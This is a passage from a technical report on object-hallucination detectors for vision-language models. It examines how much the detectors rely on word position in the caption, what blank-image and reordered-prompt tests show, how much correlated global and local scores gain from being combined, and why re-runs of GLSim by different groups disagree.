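Internal Confidence, which uses only image tokens, did not change. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) moved in the opposite direction. Its hallucination scores for the objects rose when the earlier sentences were removed, and position accounted for roughly 46% of that rise. The rest can be explained by the missing context, since "spoon" is less predictable without an earlier sentence about a kitchen.

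GLSim's local score works much like Contextual Lens, so the difference between the two detectors may mean that most of GLSim's dependence on position comes from its global score. If so, adding the global score to the local one partly means adding information about position to information about the image. This is only an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not test GLSim's two scores separately, and the two detectors use different layers.

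The percentages measure changes in the scores, not shares of the detectors' accuracy. The filler also has some content, since parts of it mention shadows, surfaces or background details, and a caption can repeat the same filler sentence.

Some of the attention sums' dependence on position is arithmetic, because a word's attention weights must add up to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens, the 30 tokens of instruction and start marker, and a 20-token prefix would give the image 92% of its attention and the prefix 3%. With a 120-token prefix, the image would get 79% and the prefix 17%. For this head, SVAR and PAS would both rank mentions exactly by position.

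Real heads do not spread their attention this evenly, but the arithmetic helps explain why attention to the start marker detected hallucinations almost as well as PAS in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, since a word's position alone could produce that result.

Position could also explain why PAS did better than the slower method it replaced, which compares the model's predictions with and without the right picture. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO, the three versions of that comparison that Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tried had AUROCs of 71.7%, 73.8% and 76.6%, while PAS had 84.2%. Errors in estimating the predictions without the picture may account for some of the gap, but PAS probably also benefits from position, which the comparisons measure less directly.

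### Simpson's paradox in attention

SVAR is based on the assumption that a model attends more to the image when it mentions a real object than when it mentions a hallucinated one. Zohrabi and colleagues found that this held for LLaVA-1.5-7B across all mentions combined. But when they compared mentions at the same position in the text, attention to the image was as high or higher for hallucinated objects at most positions.

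This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference within subgroups reverses in the pooled data. The invented numbers below show how it happens.

| Part of caption | Real mentions | Their average attention | Hallucinated mentions | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 14% | 10 | 15% |
| Late | 30 | 8% | 30 | 9% |
| Whole caption | 120 | 12.5% | 40 | 10.5% |

In both parts of the caption, attention to the image is slightly higher for hallucinated mentions than for real ones. But attention falls as the caption goes on, and three quarters of the real mentions come early while three quarters of the hallucinated ones come late. The real mentions therefore have the higher average overall. If every mention had the average attention for its type and part of the caption, attention would have an AUROC of 56% over the whole caption and 0% within either part.

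A word attends more strongly to the image when the caption first mentions an object than when it mentions that object again. Hallucinated objects usually appear only once, while real ones are often mentioned again. At any fixed position, the real group therefore contains more repeated mentions, which lower its average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

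Most detector tests score only first mentions, so that last comparison is the relevant one for them. It suggests that SVAR's accuracy on this model comes mainly from position, although Zohrabi and colleagues used only the 20 most attended patches and SVAR adds up attention to all of them.

More detailed attention patterns contain information beyond position. A classifier that used thousands of attention values had an AUROC of 92.2% on ordinary test data. When the researchers rebalanced the test so that position no longer predicted the label, its AUROC was still 87.6%. Its accuracy fell further, from 89.8% to 72.5%, because its threshold suited the original mix of classes and positions. Training on balanced data raised accuracy to 77.6% but barely changed the AUROC. The remaining signal could come from the picture or from the wording of the caption, and this test cannot distinguish between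 them.

### Taking the picture away

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by giving LLaVA-1.5-13B a blank grey image when they recomputed the scores, while keeping its captions and the labels from the original photographs. The model had no visual evidence about which objects were present, so a score that relies on such evidence should do no better than chance.

SVAR and PAS barely changed when the picture was removed. GLSim and Contextual Lens fell to just above chance, while Internal Confidence, NLL and entropy fell to chance or below. On newer models, though, some of the attention sums also got worse.

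GLSim's fall in the blank-image test is compatible with the finding that position accounts for two thirds of the change in its score, because that finding concerns how far the average score moved, while the blank-image test measured how well the scores ranked mentions. With a grey image, the score may still drift with position, but by too little to outweigh other differences between words. GLSim's usual ranking depends on a real photograph, but this doesn't prove that the score detects the object itself, since a grey rectangle also removes the scene and is an unusual input for the model.

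*VisER* reports similar tests of its own detector. Its authors also shuffled the patches of each image, and in a separate test removed the prefix. The detector adds Visual Evidence (VE), which checks the scene against the patches, to Visual Reliance (VR), which compares support from the image with support from the prefix. The AUROCs were:

| Model and input | VE | VR | VisER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 83.88% | 78.22% | 86.17% |
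| LLaVA-1.5-7B, blank image | 67.74% | 70.86% | 71.38% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, shuffled patches | 74.34% | 74.44% | 77.99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, prefix removed | 83.88% | 50.00% | 83.88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 80.01% | 77.78% | 83.82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, blank image | 55.58% | 68.34% | 61.89% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, shuffled patches | 69.60% | 73.89% | 74.93% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, prefix removed | 80.01% | 50.00% | 80.01% |

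With a blank image, VisER kept 59% of its advantage over guessing on the smaller model and 35% on the larger one. This remaining advantage must come from the caption, because a blank image contains no evidence. Word position is a likely source, especially for VR, whose text term tends to rise as the prefix grows. Word choice is another, because models hallucinate some objects more often than others, and the logit lens can give some words higher probabilities even on a grey image.

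Shuffling the image patches is a milder test because it breaks up shapes and the layout of the scene but leaves colours and textures in place. On the smaller model, shuffling lowered VisER's AUROC by 8.2 points, and a blank image lowered it by a further 6.6. On the larger model, the drops were 8.9 and a further 13.0 points. Both the arrangement of the image and its content therefore contribute to the score.

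The test without the prefix is much less informative, because the formula determines its result. With no prefix, the text term is zero and VR is 1 for every mention, so VR's AUROC has to be 50%. The full score then ranks mentions exactly as VE does. VE did not change, even though it uses the hidden vector at the object word, which contains information from earlier words. The researchers therefore seem to have removed the prefix from the formula but not from the model's input, so the test does not show how much the prefix influences VE.

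### Hallucinations that survive without the picture

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort hallucinations into language-based ones, which persist without the picture, and image-sensitive ones, which change. The white-box detectors' advantage over NLL and entropy came from the language-based group, where position alone could also beat both scores. So a detector does not necessarily need visual evidence to catch these errors.

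The split partly favours this result. If the model predicts a word even with a grey image, the earlier text makes that word likely, so NLL will often misclassify it as safe. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the image-sensitive group may include language-based errors that changed only because a grey image is so unlike the pictures the model normally receives.

SVAR and PAS did better than guessing on image-sensitive hallucinations, although on several models they hardly respond to the image. This result does not fit a simple division between language and vision. One possible reason is that visual errors also tend to come late in the caption, because small objects are hard to see and are mentioned late. Chen and colleagues leave the question open.

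### Asking for small objects first

If an object's position in the caption helps detect hallucinations because models describe prominent objects first, changing the order should make this signal fail. Chen and colleagues asked the VLMs to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things first and the most prominent ones afterwards. Such an order could be useful in descriptions for visually impaired people. For the main comparison, they used only objects that appeared in both the original and new captions, so that a change in the mix of objects would not explain the results.

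On LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinations moved much closer to the start. SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance, and position did no better than NLL and entropy. Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim now did better than the attention sums. The attention sums also declined on the newer VLMs, but less severely.

The opposite prompt, which asked for the most obvious objects first and background details later, instead raised the AUROC of position divided by caption length on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 84.6% to 85.7%.

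The position baseline's performance depends on the images as well as the prompt. Its average AUROC across six VLMs fell from 80.5% on COCO to 66.5% on Objects365, where some models' hallucinations less reliably appear late in the output. GLSim fell less, from 79.5% to 71.4%, so it was one point behind the baseline on COCO but almost five points ahead on Objects365.

### A real clue or a shortcut

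There is a good case for using position, because in ordinary captions objects mentioned later are more likely to be hallucinated. This pattern holds when the random sampling changes or the prompt is worded slightly differently. When Zohrabi and colleagues left position and repetition out of HaloProbe's inputs, 37.4% of the captions that GPT-5 edited still contained a hallucination, compared with 17.6% for the full detector.

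The argument against using position is that it is a shortcut that works only when the caption follows the usual order. It tends to miss a hallucination in the first sentence and to flag a real object, such as a spoon, in the last. A user who asks for small objects first, or asks a question with a one-word answer, benefits little or not at all. The shortcut can also be hard to notice, because a detector such as PAS is described as measuring how much the model relies on its own text, and a high AUROC on ordinary captions seems to confirm that description.

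These two views are compatible if the detector uses position explicitly. Counting tokens takes almost no computation, so an internal score is worth computing only if it adds information beyond that count. HaloProbe takes this approach by modeling position and repetition separately. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with the position baseline and measuring how strongly the detector responds to the image.

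Neither check alone can separate the three things a score might be using: position, wording and the picture. A combined test could. It would compare a real and a hallucinated object only if both were first mentions at nearly the same position, and count how often the detector ranked the real one higher. It would then repeat the count with a blank image. The expected results are:

| What the score uses | Matched positions, original image | Matched positions, blank image |
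|---|---|---|
| Only position | about 50% | about 50% |
| Only the wording of the caption | above 50% | about the same as with the original |
| Only the picture | above 50% | about 50% |

Zohrabi and colleagues' balanced test covers part of the first column for trained classifiers, but neither Park and Li nor Chen and colleagues report position-matched results for GLSim. The most useful test would score GLSim's global half, its local half and their sum separately. In ordinary captions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sum beat the better half by 4.4 points. If that gain disappeared at matched positions, the global score would mainly have been adding information about word order. If the gain remained with the original image but disappeared with the blank one, it would have come from the image.

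## How independent the two signals are, and how much that matters

Adding a local score to a global one helps only if the local score contains evidence that the global score lacks. The within-class correlation, r, measures how much the two scores overlap, and is calculated among real mentions alone or among hallucinated mentions alone. If r is close to 1, a real object with an unusually low global score almost always has an unusually low local score too, so the local score cannot correct the global one. If r is 0, a low global score for a real object does not predict a low local score.

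Medical statisticians face the same problem when deciding whether a second blood test is worth adding to the first, and their formulas apply directly to hallucination detectors.

### When a second score helps

Suppose a score is normally distributed among both real and hallucinated mentions, with the same standard deviation in each class. Its separation, d, is the difference between the two class averages divided by that standard deviation. If real mentions average 0.42, hallucinated ones average 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d = 1.2.

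The difference between the scores of a random real mention and a random hallucinated one has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 1.2 gives Φ(0.85), or 80%.

Now take two scores with separations d1 and d2, where d1 is the larger, and the same r in both classes. Part of the second score repeats the first. Subtracting r times the first score removes that part and leaves a remainder with a gap of d2 − r·d1 and a variance of 1 − r². The remainder is uncorrelated with the first score, and the squared separations of uncorrelated scores add up:

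d² = d1² + (d2 − r·d1)² / (1 − r²) = (d1² + d2² − 2·r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)

A weighted sum reaches this value with the right weights. In *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (2011), Bansal and Pepe give weights proportional to d1 − r·d2 for the first score and d2 − r·d1 for the second, with each score measured in standard deviations. No other rule does better under these assumptions, and Su and Liu note in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (1993) that such a sum catches the most cases at every false-alarm rate.

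*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports AUROCs for simulated patients. With separations of 1 and 0.5, the AUROC was 77.0% at a correlation (r) of 0.2, 77.7% at 0.1 and 79.5% at −0.1. The formula gives values within 0.1 percentage points of these.

The next table applies the formula to a score with an AUROC of 80% and a second score that is equally good or weaker.

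| AUROC of second score | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.8% | 88.3% | 85.2% | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 84.1%* |
| 60% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 81.6%* | 92.4%* |

A negative correlation between the two scores is better than independence, because the second score then tends to be high where the first is wrongly low. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) prove in *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers* that negative correlation between two useful predictors is often better than zero correlation.

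The weaker score adds nothing when r = d2/d1, because the remainder then has no gap. This happens at r = 0.62 for the 70% score and r = 0.30 for the 60% score. At higher r the combination improves again, but only with a negative weight on the weaker score (marked with an asterisk). Bansal and Pepe give the example of a patient's earlier test result, which may be useless for diagnosis by itself. Subtracting it from the current result gives the change, which can be very informative. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did a similar subtraction when they compared a word's logit with and without the right picture. GLSim cannot subtract one score from the other, because its weight w must lie between 0 and 1.

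Someone without labels may simply standardise the two scores and add them. The sum has a gap of d1 + d2 and a standard deviation of √(2(1 + r)), so it beats the better score only if

d2/d1 > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

The right-hand side is 0.41 when r is 0, 0.64 when r is 0.35 and 0.90 when r is 0.8. With AUROCs of 80% and 60%, d2/d1 is only 0.30. Even if those two scores were independent, adding them with equal weights would lower the AUROC from 80% to 78.1%, although the best weights would raise it to 81.0%.

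### What GLSim's results imply

Park and Li published AUROCs for GLSim's global score, its local score and their sum, so the formula can be run backwards to find r. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the global score's 79.3% corresponds to a separation of 1.155 and the local score's 78.8% to 1.131. If the two were independent, the best sum would have a separation of √(1.155² + 1.131²) = 1.617 and an AUROC of 87.3%. The observed 83.7% corresponds to a separation of 1.389, which requires an r of about 0.35. (The equation has a second solution near 1, but it needs a negative weight.)

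The first three columns of numbers below are from Park and Li's paper. The last two were calculated for this report from their results.

| Model and version | Global | Local | Sum | Sum if r were 0 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.3% | 78.8% | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, best patch only | 79.3% | 76.5% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, straight-line distance | 80.2% | 79.9% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 0.44 |
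| Shikra | 78.9% | 76.8% | 83.0% | 86.1% | 0.30 |
| Shikra, best patch only | 78.9% | 73.1% | 81.0% | 84.4% | 0.35 |
| Shikra, straight-line distance | 77.2% | 75.6% | 81.3% | 84.6% | 0.31 |

All six values fall between 0.30 and 0.44, so the two scores seem to overlap moderately. On LLaVA, adding the two scores together gained 4.4 points, compared with the 8.0 it would have gained if they were independent.

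These estimates of r are rough. Park and Li's fused AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across random seeds on LLaVA and 0.7 on Shikra. Shifting the AUROC by one standard deviation either way, with the other figures fixed, gives an r between 0.32 and 0.39 on LLaVA and between 0.23 and 0.38 on Shikra. Elsewhere, the paper gives conflicting figures for Shikra, 79.8% for the global score and 82.0% for the sum. Using those would raise r to 0.48.

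The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for real and hallucinated mentions. If r differs between the two groups, the calculation gives the average of the two r values.

Finally, the estimate of r assumes that Park and Li found the best weight. If they did not, the best weighted sum performs better than the published one, and the true r is lower. For example, if the local score had twice as much influence on LLaVA's ranking as the global score, when the best split is almost equal, the same 83.7% would imply an r of 0.26.

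The gain may also be overstated, because Park and Li chose the layers and the number of patches for the combined score. Layers chosen for the global score alone might raise its 79.3%, which would shrink the combined score's lead over the best single score.

### Pairings that added almost nothing

Some of Park and Li's other pairings barely improved on the better of their two scores alone. In one, they chose the patches for the local score by attention instead of the logit lens. In another, they kept the usual local score but replaced the last prompt token with the average of all image tokens. The last three columns were again calculated for this report.

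| Pairing | Better score | Weaker score | Sum | Sum if r were 0 | Implied r | r at which the weaker score adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches chosen by attention, LLaVA | 79.3% | 66.3% | 79.4% | 82.1% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Patches chosen by attention, Shikra | 79.8% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Average image token, LLaVA | 78.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Average image token, Shikra | 76.8% | 66.7% | 77.0% | 80.2% | 0.47 | 0.59 |

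The attention pairing failed mainly because its local score was weak. Its implied correlation on LLaVA (r = 0.43) was the same as that of the best-patch version, which gained 2.7 points. At that correlation, combining two equally good scores can still help, but adding a much weaker score to a good one gains almost nothing.

The average image token averages the same vectors that supply the local score, so the two scores share much of their input. On LLaVA, their implied r is higher than that of the standard pairing. On Shikra, it is about the same as the 0.48 from the matching set of figures. A global score can therefore repeat much of the local evidence.

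Poor weights could also explain some of these results. For the attention pairing on LLaVA, an equal-weight sum of standardised scores would reach 79.4% if r were only 0.14. Park and Li do not report whether they searched for a new weight for each pairing, so the true r could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.43, or lower if their weight was worse than equal weighting.

A third variant selected patches by cosine similarity. On LLaVA, its local score reached 76.2%, nearly as accurate as the standard one, but the sum reached only 80.7%, which implies an r of 0.58. If r had stayed at 0.35, the sum would have reached about 82.5%. More than half of the shortfall from GLSim's 83.7% would then come from greater overlap between the two signals, and the rest from the weaker local score. This fits the idea that the logit lens helps because it is partly separate from the cosine similarity used for scoring.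 But the pattern reverses on Shikra, where the implied r is 0.34 when cosine similarity selects the patches and 0.48 when the lens does.

### Correlation within a class and across all mentions

The correlation across all mentions is easier to compute because it needs no labels, but it doesn't measure whether the two detectors' errors are related. Two good detectors both give higher scores to real objects, so their scores are correlated across the whole dataset even when their errors are unrelated.

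If a share π of mentions is real, the correlation across all mentions is

r_all = (r + π(1 − π)·d1·d2) / √[(1 + π(1 − π)·d1²)(1 + π(1 − π)·d2²)]

In Park and Li's LLaVA-1.5-7B test, 78% of the mentioned objects were in the image. If two scores separated real from hallucinated objects as well as GLSim's do, they would have a correlation of 0.18 across all mentions even if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.35 between their errors would appear as 0.47 overall. A researcher who discarded one of two detectors because of a high overall correlation might therefore be rejecting it for a correlation that comes partly from its accuracy.

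The overall correlation can also hide the correlations within each class. In the six-mention example used earlier to illustrate GLSim, the global and local scores have a correlation of 0.85 among the four real objects. For the two hallucinated objects, the table and the handbag, it is −1, because the object with the higher global score has the lower local score. Across all six mentions it is −0.05, so the scores would appear unrelated.

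Those invented scores also make fusion look easier than it is. Their average within-class correlation is −0.07, and a correlation that low would have produced an AUROC of about 88% on LLaVA. Real global and local scores evidently share more of their errors than the scores in the table and handbag examples do.

### Why the scores make the same errors

A cause that affects both scores raises r. Scene expectation may be one such cause, since the image tokens over a birthday cake may carry some of the same scene information as the last prompt token. Object size could also raise r among mentions of objects that are in the image, since a bus that fills the picture is likely to score well on both measures and a distant cup is likely to score badly on both.

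GLSim adds a shared cause of its own, because both halves use the hidden vector at the object word, which the prefix influences.

Position in the caption is another possible explanation for the correlation, and it could be enough by itself. If two scores are related only through a shared cause, their correlation is the product of each score's correlation with that cause. If GLSim's two scores both fell as the caption went on, each with a within-class correlation of −0.6 with position, position alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them, almost exactly the value implied for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

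Unlike the other causes, position also predicts the label in ordinary captions. It can make each score more accurate while making the second one more redundant, and adding the scores then counts position twice. A detector could instead use position once, as a separate input, and remove its influence from the global and local scores. Those scores would then probably be less accurate individually but also less correlated.

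Sharing errors puts a ceiling on what more scores of the same kind can achieve. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally accurate scores with the same r between every pair, the best sum has

d² = d1² × n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If the correlation between each pair of scores is 0.35, two scores are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 2.4, and adding more never brings the total above 2.9. Adding a tenth similarity score may therefore help less than adding one weak score that makes different mistakes.

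### When a weighted sum is the wrong rule

In Park and Li's two examples, each score exposes a hallucination that the other misses, a pattern that a single r does not capture well. Bansal and Pepe studied the medical equivalent, a disease with subtypes that different blood tests detect. They set each test to catch 18.3% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy people. When the first test responded to only 15% of cases, the best rule for combining the two tests caught 29% of cases and a weighted sum caught 24%. When it responded to 40% of cases, the figures were 27% and 23%.

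Combining complementary tests does not guarantee a large gain, and in these cases a weighted sum achieved only about half of the possible gain. The best rule raises an alarm when either test result is strongly abnormal. The similar rule for a hallucination detector is to take the lower of the global and local scores, which did 3.4 points better than their plain average in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

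A weighted sum can also do worse than the best possible combination when r differs between the classes. Bansal and Pepe combined two tests, each with an AUROC of 70%. When the tests were uncorrelated among both patients and healthy people, the best combination detected 27.6% of cases at the same 5% false-alarm rate. When the correlation was 0.6 among patients and zero among healthy people, it detected 34.9%. In the second case, the best rule also depends on whether the results agree, because two high values together are more typical of a patient than one high and one ordinary value.

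Object size could make the global and local scores rise and fall together for real objects but not for hallucinated ones. Agreement between the scores would then be evidence that an object is real, and multiplying them might capture some of that evidence. If the scores were more strongly correlated for hallucinated objects, agreement would instead suggest a hallucination. The choice between adding and multiplying the scores therefore depends partly on how correlated they are within each group, which detector papers rarely report.

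More flexible rules need more labels. Bansal and Pepe searched for good pairs among 100 possible markers of colon cancer, using training data from 70 people. Searching every pair usually gave worse results on new people than searching only the ten best individual markers. When they enlarged the dataset fifty-fold by copying it with slight random changes, the top pair from the full search did better in 95% of repetitions, using a formula that let one marker's effect depend on the other. Copied records make the test easier than 3,500 new people would, but the small-sample result is still a warning for anyone who tries many pairs of scores on a few hundred labelled captions.

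### Correlations between whole detectors

Chen and colleagues measured how closely whole detectors agree on LLaVA-1.5-13B using Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings that two scores produce. Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS each had a correlation of at least 0.70 with token position and at least 0.69 with one another. Their correlations with Internal Confidence, negative log-likelihood (NLL) and entropy were at most 0.43.

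These correlations cover all mentions, so they overstate the overlap in errors. For GLSim and SVAR, which have AUROCs of 82.8% and 81.4%, an overall correlation of 0.69 corresponds to a within-class correlation of about 0.6, and the best sum of the two would reach an AUROC of about 85%. For GLSim and NLL, an overall correlation of 0.43 corresponds to a within-class correlation of about 0.33. NLL's AUROC is only 72.2%, but adding it would still raise GLSim's AUROC by about one point.

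Position could account for much of the agreement within the first group. If two detectors had nothing else in common and each correlated with position at 0.83, they would correlate with each other at 0.69.

SVAR's correlation with position and NLL's correlation with entropy were consistent across all six VLMs, but other correlations varied. For example, Internal Confidence had higher correlations with the other white-box detectors on InstructBLIP-7B and InternVL2-8B. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because text influences those models' image vectors before the vectors reach the main language model.

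On Gemma-4-E4B-it, Contextual Lens and GLSim were very weakly correlated, although both use cosine similarity. Combining them would still help little, because Contextual Lens had an AUROC of 53.9% on that model. Even with a correlation of 0, it would raise GLSim's 80.2% by only about 0.2 points.

### What each group of detectors adds

To find out whether the detectors contain different information, Chen and colleagues combined them with logistic regression. They started with token position and added the detectors in groups, beginning with those that depended most on position. They trained each combination on 5,000 COCO images and tested it on another 5,000. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B were as follows, with hallucinated mentions as the positive class and 0.23 as the level for guessing:

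| Detectors in the combination | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Token position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

How well a detector performs alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. SVAR and PAS each had an AUROC above 81% alone but added almost nothing when combined with position. NLL and entropy were the two weakest detectors, yet adding them to all the other signals still raised the AUPR by 0.05.

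Each group's measured gain depends on the order in which the groups were added. SVAR and PAS came right after position, so overlap with position alone would be enough to make them look redundant. NLL and entropy came last, so their gain is beyond what all the other groups provided, which is stronger evidence that they add separate information. That information may not be about the image, because the two scores also reflect how predictable a word is from the text before it, and a classifier may use that to correct the other detectors.

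Combining position with the seven detectors gave an AUROC of 89%, compared with 83% for position alone. The bell-curve formula would predict 99% if all these signals were independent. An AUROC of 89% is what 1.6 independent detectors as accurate as PAS would achieve.

The full combination was also the best on the other five VLMs, but the useful groups differed:

- SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position for Qwen3VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. On Qwen3VL and Gemma, Chen and colleagues link this to a somewhat weaker correlation with position.
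- Contextual Lens and GLSim added significant information on every model except Qwen3VL-8B, where both were among the weakest detectors.
- Internal Confidence helped mainly on the two LLaVA models, and so did NLL and entropy.

We therefore cannot expect any fixed set of detectors to complement one another on every VLM. These combinations also do not directly test whether combining global and local scores helps, because the classifier took GLSim as a single number, alongside Contextual Lens, and could not change the relative weights of GLSim's global and local scores.

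Chen and colleagues also had one VLM write the captions and another supply the hidden vectors for the detector, trying every pairing of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen3VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Contextual Lens always did worst with Gemma's vectors, and GLSim always did worst with Qwen3VL's, whichever model had written the caption. The detectors' weaknesses may therefore come more from which model supplies the vectors than from the captions, though the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

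Less correlated scores could also come from checking the same caption with a second VLM and adding its score to the first model's. If the models have different image encoders, their scores might share fewer visual errors than two scores from one model. The scores could still be correlated, however, because both models would receive the same prefix, with the word at the same position. Chen and colleagues did not combine scores across models, so the size of any gain is unknown.

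### The missing measurement

Neither Park and Li nor Chen and colleagues report the correlation between GLSim's global and local scores within each class, so the implied values of 0.35 and 0.30 are only substitutes. Measuring it would take little work, since every run of GLSim already computes both scores. Park and Li's LLaVA-1.5-7B test contained 14,910 real and 4,121 hallucinated mentions, enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.03 in each class if the mentions are treated as independent.

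The value of r among hallucinated mentions matters most for Park and Li's explanation. If most hallucinations resemble either the dining table or the handbag, a high global score should usually come with a low local one, and r should be negative. A clearly positive r would mean that both scores tend to miss the same hallucinations.

Researchers should then repeat the calculation at matched positions. If r fell from 0.35 to near 0, position would be the main source of the overlap. They would also need to recalculate d1 and d2 for the same mentions, because removing the effect of position could make the scores both more independent and less accurate. They would need all three values to calculate how much summing the scores would still improve detection.

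## Whether the gain holds on newer models and under better labels

Park and Li tested the two halves of GLSim separately on only two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Shikra, both from 2023. Newer VLMs tend to hallucinate less and process images differently, so the gain of about four points from combining the halves may not carry over to them. Other groups have since run the complete GLSim score on newer models, usually to compare it with their own detectors. One example is *TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Instruction Lens Score paper.

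The table compares GLSim's AUROC on COCO with that of the best detector in the same test that uses a single kind of signal.

| Model | Test | GLSim | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Park and Li | 83.7% | 75.4% (Contextual Lens) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Lai and colleagues | 83.2% | 74.0% (SVAR) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | *VisER* | 84.1% | 82.5% (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 83.5% | 84.0% (PAS) |
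| MiniGPT-4 | Park and Li | 87.0% | 84.9% (Contextual Lens) |
| MiniGPT-4 | *VisER* | 80.7% | 85.9% (SVAR) |
| Shikra | Park and Li | 83.0% | 70.7% (SVAR) |
| Shikra | *VisER* | 75.0% | 79.5% (PAS) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Park and Li | 76.1% | 70.8% (SVAR) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | *VisER* | 69.7% | 74.0% (PAS) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Wu and colleagues | 74.1% | 72.3% (SVAR) |
| InternVL3-8B | Park and Li | 73.2% | 68.8% (SVAR) |
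| InternVL3-8B | *VisER* | 67.2% | 77.2% (Contextual Lens) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Lai and colleagues | 68.0% | 73.1% (SVAR) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Wu and colleagues | 76.9% | 75.5% (SVAR) |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | Lai and colleagues | 67.1% | 70.4% (SVAR) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Lai and colleagues | 73.3% | 75.4% (SVAR) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Chen and colleagues | 64.7% | 79.3% (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Chen and colleagues | 80.2% | 76.2% (SVAR) |

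On LLaVA-1.5-7B, four groups got nearly the same figure for GLSim. Its lead is less stable than its score. The two tests in which GLSim won by eight or nine points did not include PAS, the attention to earlier words in the caption. In the two that did, GLSim was 1.6 points ahead and 0.5 points behind. (Wu and colleagues also list LLaVA-1.5-7B, but most of their figures for it match Park and Li's exactly and are probably copies.)

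Results on newer models conflict. GLSim beat every individual signal on Gemma-4-E4B-it but lost to SVAR in both tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, and whether it won on the other models depended on who ran the test. The models' age alone doesn't explain this, because GLSim's scores on the older MiniGPT-4 and Shikra also fell by six to eight points when another group ran it. Chen and colleagues found that at least one individual signal beat GLSim on five of their six models.

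GLSim does worse on Objects365. Lai and colleagues found that it beat the single signals on LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell behind at least one of them on the other four models. Wu and colleagues found it behind on all three of their newer models, by 2.0 to 7.3 points. On Pascal VOC, which has only 20 kinds of object, *VisER* reports that GLSim led on two older models, tied on LLaVA-1.5-7B and lost on MiniGPT-4.

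### Why the re-runs disagree

The other detectors' results may help explain why GLSim's scores differ between tests. On InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all five detectors that Park and Li compared with GLSim scored 3.0 to 12.0 points higher in *VisER*'s test than in theirs, while GLSim scored about six points lower. Similarly, on Qwen3-VL-8B, GLSim scored 8.6 points lower in Chen and colleagues' test than in Lai and colleagues', while five other detectors used in both tests scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher.

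Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and entropy have no settings to tune, yet on InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B they scored six to nine points higher in one test than in the other. The images, captions, labels or code must therefore differ between the tests. But such differences would not normally lower GLSim's score while raising the other methods' scores, so something specific to GLSim is probably also involved.

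GLSim's four settings are the most obvious possible explanation for its results on InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Park and Li published settings for four older models, but not for these two. *VisER* used the original settings "when available" but does not list the ones it chose for GLSim on these two models. Badly chosen layers could easily lower GLSim's scores by several points.

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for Qwen3-VL-8B. Chen and colleagues searched for the best settings, chose eight patches, and still got only 64.7%. Lai and colleagues used 16 patches and got 73.3%. Their combination of settings may have been outside the range Chen and colleagues searched, or the two groups' code may differ.

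Two papers from the same research group, one by Lai and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, test LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on COCO and report the same figures, to two decimal places, for NLL, entropy, Internal Confidence and Contextual Lens. In Wu and colleagues' paper, however, SVAR is 2.4 points higher and GLSim is 8.9 points higher, which moves GLSim from five points behind SVAR to 1.5 points ahead. Since the other four figures are identical, the group probably kept the same captions and labels and reran these two detectors with different settings or code. If so, a choice that neither paper describes reversed the ranking of SVAR and GLSim.

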